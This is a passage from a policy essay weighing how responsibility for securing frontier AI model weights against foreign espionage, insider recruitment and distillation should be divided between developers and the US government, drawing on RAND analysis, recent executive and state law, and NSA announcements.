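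Rosen, who told the same newspaper that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fully met level 3, wants the government to contribute as well. In Mehta's account, she argues that the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialised expertise, which is the central idea of shared protection. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, similarly calls for classified briefings, a lead federal agency and detailed but voluntary security guidelines. It also recommends that officials learn much more about the models companies use internally, since Chinese hackers might otherwise know more about them than American leaders do. Brundage and Nevo would add public money for research.

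The best-known case for direct government control is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would eventually lead the most advanced AI work and that the core researchers would move to a secure location. He thought only a state could protect such work from other states. Nevo's government-owned data centres would be a more limited form of government control.

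Arnold stops a little short of this. For the riskiest models, he wants government-audited data centres, federal clearances for staff, and a classification system that would make the models and the methods of building them state secrets. He thinks a full "Manhattan Project-like program" may not be necessary, and describes the public spending as a co-investment with the companies. The companies would still own the buildings, but the government would make many of the important decisions about what happened inside.

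### Lessons from power grids and defence contractors

Getting companies to comply is a separate problem from deciding where to draw the line. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied how other American industries get companies to adopt security standards. They counted seven sets of rules but listed eight, including those for nuclear reactors, chemical plants, medical records and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and sketched four governance models for AI.

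Under a legal mandate, Congress would create a regulator that could inspect developers, test their defences and punish failures. A federal purchasing condition would bar developers from selling to government agencies until they passed an outside audit. With industry certification, developers would write the standards themselves, and each could choose whether to join. Under voluntary cooperation, no standard would be compulsory, but the government would help with particular problems such as testing and staff vetting.

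| Model | Security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | High | High | Heavy |
| Condition of federal purchase | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | Light |

RAND scored each model on how well it limits the burden, so its "low" for the legal mandate appears here as "heavy". The ratings are informed opinions. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to say which existing rules had made companies most secure, and they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies. Much of the difference in the ratings arises because a law would bind every developer of a high-risk AI model, while the other models would bind only developers that chose to take part.

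The case histories are better evidence than the ratings. The Pentagon at first let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors checked a sample and found that some didn't require a second proof of identity at login and some didn't properly handle known flaws. The Pentagon now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment. Some electricity companies didn't fully follow the voluntary rules set by their industry's standards body, so the body asked Congress for the power to penalise them and received it in 2005. Both cases are evidence against relying on AI developers' published promises.

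RAND's proposed legal mandate would aim for roughly level 3 security as a baseline, and for levels 3 and 4 where the threat comes from states. Its condition for government purchases would require the equivalent of level 5 for models that handle secret and top-secret data. No developer can currently meet that standard, so agencies would have to waive the rule or do without frontier models for such work.

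The legal mandate would also sort developers by the amount of computing used in training, with the strictest duties above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This amount is easy to measure, but the threshold may miss a small model trained on a large one's answers. A thief might want the small model just as much because it is cheaper to run.

In all three models with common standards, companies bear most of the cost, and RAND discusses public help mainly under voluntary cooperation. But the government can also help companies that it compels to meet a standard. RAND's legal mandate would already let NSA or CISA specialists test developers' defences, and Congress could add threat briefings and vetting to the same law. Shared protection would work best with this mix of help and compulsion, because a developer that can ignore the standard has little reason to pay to meet it.

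### What the law requires now

American federal policy is closest to private responsibility. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, makes it national policy to "protect American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries." But the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't require developers to secure their model weights.

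Most of the order is about how attackers could use AI to harm other people's computers. It directs the Treasury, working with the NSA and CISA, to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

The order's framework for new models is voluntary. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. That access comes with protections against leaks and disloyal insiders, but they apply only to the arrangement with the government, not to the developer's security in general.

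The order adds that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models. It still leaves room for a rule about guarding model weights, because such a rule need not be a licence, though a broad one would probably need an act of Congress.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can comply. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects.

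The code's explicit minimum therefore leaves out foreign governments. They can still count as "expected" attackers, and a developer would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect them after the NSA has publicly announced that foreign spies are targeting the industry. But a duty that depends on what a company expects gives less certainty than the NRC's list of armed attackers. The code also doesn't offer public help with the cost.

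California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. A developer of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer, but the law sets no minimum standard for that protection. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. As in the SolarWinds case, a company with modest security can satisfy much of the law by describing its security honestly.

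SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that lost its best model to a foreign intelligence service might not have to report the theft under this requirement. This gap is serious because other developers would want to know how the thieves got in, and the public has an interest in knowing who now has the model.

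### Copying a model through the front door

None of these arrangements for protecting weights would stop distillation, because distilling a model requires only its answers. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

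Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials, in talks in July, defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several.

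A business that distils a rival's model for profit isn't a state attacker merely because it is Chinese. The American developer also bears much of the loss itself, as customers move to a cheaper competitor, so it already has a good reason to pay for defences such as closing suspicious accounts and limiting how many answers one customer can collect. There is little case for subsidising these defences, but the government can help by warning the industry when the same company is using many developers' services, and by applying trade or diplomatic pressure.

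Theft and distillation can also reinforce each other. The Cipher Brief article warns that a thief could use a stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones. The thief could collect as many answers from the stolen model as its computers could produce, and the developer could not stop it by closing an account.

### The NSA's offer

On December 8, 2026, the NSA announced that it was working with AI companies to defend them against foreign intelligence services, which it said "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency promised that the companies' technology could stay secure and still "be developed at full speed with confidence."

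The announcement matters because the NSA can supply things that developers can't buy. Its AI Security Center, set up in 2023, already offers threat intelligence and simulated break-ins to defence contractors, as Mitch and colleagues describe. But it is unclear from the quoted passages which companies will get help, how much, or what they must do in return, so a developer couldn't safely leave security work undone because it expects the NSA to help.

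According to *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026), the statement also appeared to respond to reports that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research and that AI companies had paused their work under pressure from the agency. The NSA denied that it was "slowing down advances in technology," but *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow that research.

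### A technician at a rented data centre

An invented case shows how the division would work. A developer has reached level 3, and the NSA learns that a foreign intelligence service wants the weights of the developer's newest model and has approached a technician at a data centre the developer rents. Reaching level 4 would cost the developer a further $300 million a year. The lower risk of theft would be worth $120 million a year to the developer and $900 million a year to the country as a whole, including the developer.

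| Job | Mandatory standard | Shared protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Developer does the work and pays $300 million a year. Regulator decides whether it is enough. | Developer does the work and pays $120 million a year. Government covers $180 million, partly in services, and must approve the plan. |
| Warning | NSA gives and pays for any warning, and decides whether to send one. | NSA must brief cleared staff at the developer, at public expense, but decides how much detail to reveal. |
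| Emergency help | Developer hires and pays specialists. Regulator can suspend operations. | Both send staff and pay their own. Developer can disconnect at once, but needs government approval to reconnect. |
| Attribution and punishment | Government acts, pays and decides. | Government acts, pays and decides. |
| Paying for damage | Developer bears its own loss and may have to pay a fine. | Developer bears its own loss, but pays no fine for a failure by the government. |

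The developer starts hardening its security the same way in either case. Arnold points out that secure data centres take years to build, so the developer can't reach level 4 before the spies act again. But that afternoon it can take the weights out of the rented building, cut off the technician's access and tighten the limit on outgoing data. It should do this at its own expense, because its own model is in danger and nobody else can act as fast.

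The two approaches differ on the longer-term work. Under a mandatory standard, reaching level 4 leaves the developer $180 million a year worse off, so the penalty for refusing has to be larger than that. RAND's illustrative fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and can grow by $5 million a day, but RAND suggests a cap of perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. A developer with $5 billion in revenue could then be fined at most $100 million, so it would save money by paying the fine instead of complying. The capped fine would exceed $180 million only for developers with more than $9 billion in revenue. For smaller developers, the regulator's power to halt training or deployment would matter much more than the fines.

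With shared protection, the government covers the $180 million. Some of this could be cash for building work, and some could be services that only the government can provide, such as checks against intelligence records and tests by NSA hackers. The developer still designs and runs the defences. Officials can refuse to fund a poor plan, but they can't redesign the network.

The warning is the cheapest part and possibly the most valuable. Mitch and colleagues' interviewees complained that government information was sometimes irrelevant or unusable, and that too many agencies were involved. One industry expert said officials shared too much technical detail that companies could find for themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide what to spend. In this case, the developer needs to know that a foreign service is recruiting at a particular site. The NSA can pass that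 on without revealing how it found out. Under shared protection, it would have to warn the developer, but it would keep the final say over the details to protect its source.

Emergency help raises a conflict that didn't arise at Colonial. The FBI might want to leave the technician in place for a few weeks to identify the foreign officers involved, while the developer would want the technician away from its weights immediately. The developer should prevail, because nobody can get a stolen copy back. For the same reason, its staff must be able to cut every connection without asking permission.

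Reconnecting is different because each day offline costs the developer revenue, while most of the harm from reconnecting too early would fall on other people. Customers of an AI company can often use a competitor's model for a week, unlike drivers who depend on a pipeline, so it is reasonable to require government approval before the weights return to a site that a foreign service has penetrated. The agreement should set a deadline for the government's decision, perhaps 72 hours, so that a delay doesn't put the developer out of business.

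If the thieves succeed anyway, the developer bears its own loss under both arrangements, since money wouldn't bring the weights back. But if the technician had passed a government background check that the developer wasn't allowed to see or repeat, fining the developer for trusting the result would be unfair. It would also give other developers a reason to refuse government vetting.

### Taking less care, and moving more slowly

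Shared protection carries the greater risk of moral hazard. A developer would be tempted to put off ordinary work until it could describe the work as defence against a foreign state. For example, it might list the first fix to its login system as a level 4 project in its application. The remedy is to pay nothing until the developer has passed an outside test at level 3.

OpenAI and Anthropic might both fail that test, based on the ratings reported in December. The government should still give them some help, because a hostile state won't wait for them to qualify. Only funding needs to depend on the test. Warnings and test attacks cost little and don't replace spending that a developer would otherwise have to do, so the government should offer them to any serious target.

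A mandatory standard avoids that temptation, but RAND warns that rules from outside can produce a "checklist mentality", in which companies do only the minimum. Government-run sites would give the developer the least reason to take care, because officials would be responsible for nearly everything.

Any effective security arrangement would slow research, no matter who paid for it. A subsidy can pay for guards and equipment, but it can't make up for lost time. One advantage of a mandatory standard is that it applies to every American developer of the most powerful models, so none of them falls behind a domestic rival by following it. Foreign rivals, however, wouldn't have to follow it.

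How much that matters depends on the size of the American lead. The Cipher Brief article put it at seven to ten months in early 2025. By December 2026, some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. A shorter lead makes any delay more harmful. It also makes theft less useful, because a rival that is 90 days behind saves only about three months by stealing the model, unless it lacks the chips to train one as good. The strictest protection is therefore justified only for the newest models, and developers could relax it as each model becomes ordinary.

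### Too few inspectors

American agencies have often had too few staff to carry out the rules they already have, and Mitch and colleagues cite three cases as warnings. The office that enforces the medical privacy law lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, while complaints and data breaches rose. Officials went more than a decade without updating their cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and the law behind the programme expired in 2023. The federal scheme for approving cloud services was so slow that some agencies used unapproved ones.

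Overseeing AI developers should be easier in one respect, because there are few of them. A small expert team could know each company well. But the team would need people who understand both AI systems and foreign intelligence services, and the companies can pay such people far more than the government can.

If a shortage of officials prevents inspections, a developer under a mandatory standard still has a legal duty, and careful developers will try to meet it. Under shared protection, the defences above level 3 depend on government vetting, testing and money, so a developer waiting for these would remain at level 3 while a state attacked it. The agreement should therefore set a deadline for each service and let the developer buy a private substitute at public expense if the government misses it. No private substitute exists for intelligence records, so that part of the risk would remain.

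Government-run sites would need the most officials, and they wouldn't necessarily be safer. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A foreign intelligence service could use those records to look for technicians to recruit. Nextgov reported in November 2026 that hackers had broken into an unclassified system belonging to American intelligence agencies. Classified networks have much stronger protection, but running an AI service for millions of customers on one would be very difficult.

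### Who decides what researchers may study

The dispute over cryptography is an early test of how much an agency that protects a company might influence its research. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work nearly stopped in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

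The sources described three rules that the NSA was considering. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Commercial users of AI would be less able to look for weaknesses in encryption. The NSA would be the first to see any significant code-breaking discovery. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would become formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

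The proposals respond to a real danger, because a method for breaking widely used encryption could expose banks and governments around the world before they could switch to something stronger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the subject a "huge national security issue" on a podcast and said the government was right to decide who sees what and when. His agreement is notable because his own company is under restriction, though he also has reasons to stay on good terms with the agency.

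Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign AI companies will do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. The American government made the last comparable attempt in the 1990s, when it tried to control the use and export of strong encryption, and eventually gave up. The pause also delays the researchers who might find weaknesses in time to repair them. One source said Anthropic had lost nearly two months. Its lead over Chinese developers has not necessarily shrunk by that much, because the pause covers one field rather than AI research in general.

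Clearances would be especially disruptive. The other source said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work, leaving them unable to read it. American AI companies employ many foreign experts and would have to seek exemptions for them or restrict the work to American staff. Arnold's plan to treat models and training methods as state secrets would spread this problem from cryptography to much of AI research. Arnold has written books about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, but he doesn't explain in his essay how his plan would avoid that harm.

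Nothing in these reports shows that the NSA offered protection in exchange for the pause. It had reason to worry about broken encryption whether or not it was also guarding the companies. Still, the NSA now has several interests in the same research. It wants to defend American developers, but it also breaks foreign codes and would like to be the first to know of a weakness. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models count as covered frontier models, and the agency may see them before other trusted partners do. A developer that relied on the NSA for warnings and test attacks would hesitate to refuse a request to stop a line of work, even if the NSA never threatened to withdraw its help.

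Shared protection creates more of this dependence than a mandatory standard does, because the developer can't replace what it receives. A mandatory standard poses a similar problem if the regulator can suspend training, since an official could use a security complaint to stop research that the government dislikes. Government-run sites would leave the developer almost unable to refuse the government's demands.

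RAND suggests that a single agency should deal with AI developers, and considers the NSA, CISA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as candidates. Choosing one of the two civilian agencies would partly separate protection from code-breaking, but CISA has lost many of its staff and the Commerce centre has less experience with intelligence. Even then, the NSA would still supply the warnings and testers.

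The agreement with each developer should also specify that help doesn't depend on what the company chooses to study. If the government needs to stop a piece of research, it should have to issue a separate written order that has a legal basis and an end date and can be reviewed by a judge. Judges can hear classified evidence in private, so secrecy is a poor reason to rely on informal requests.
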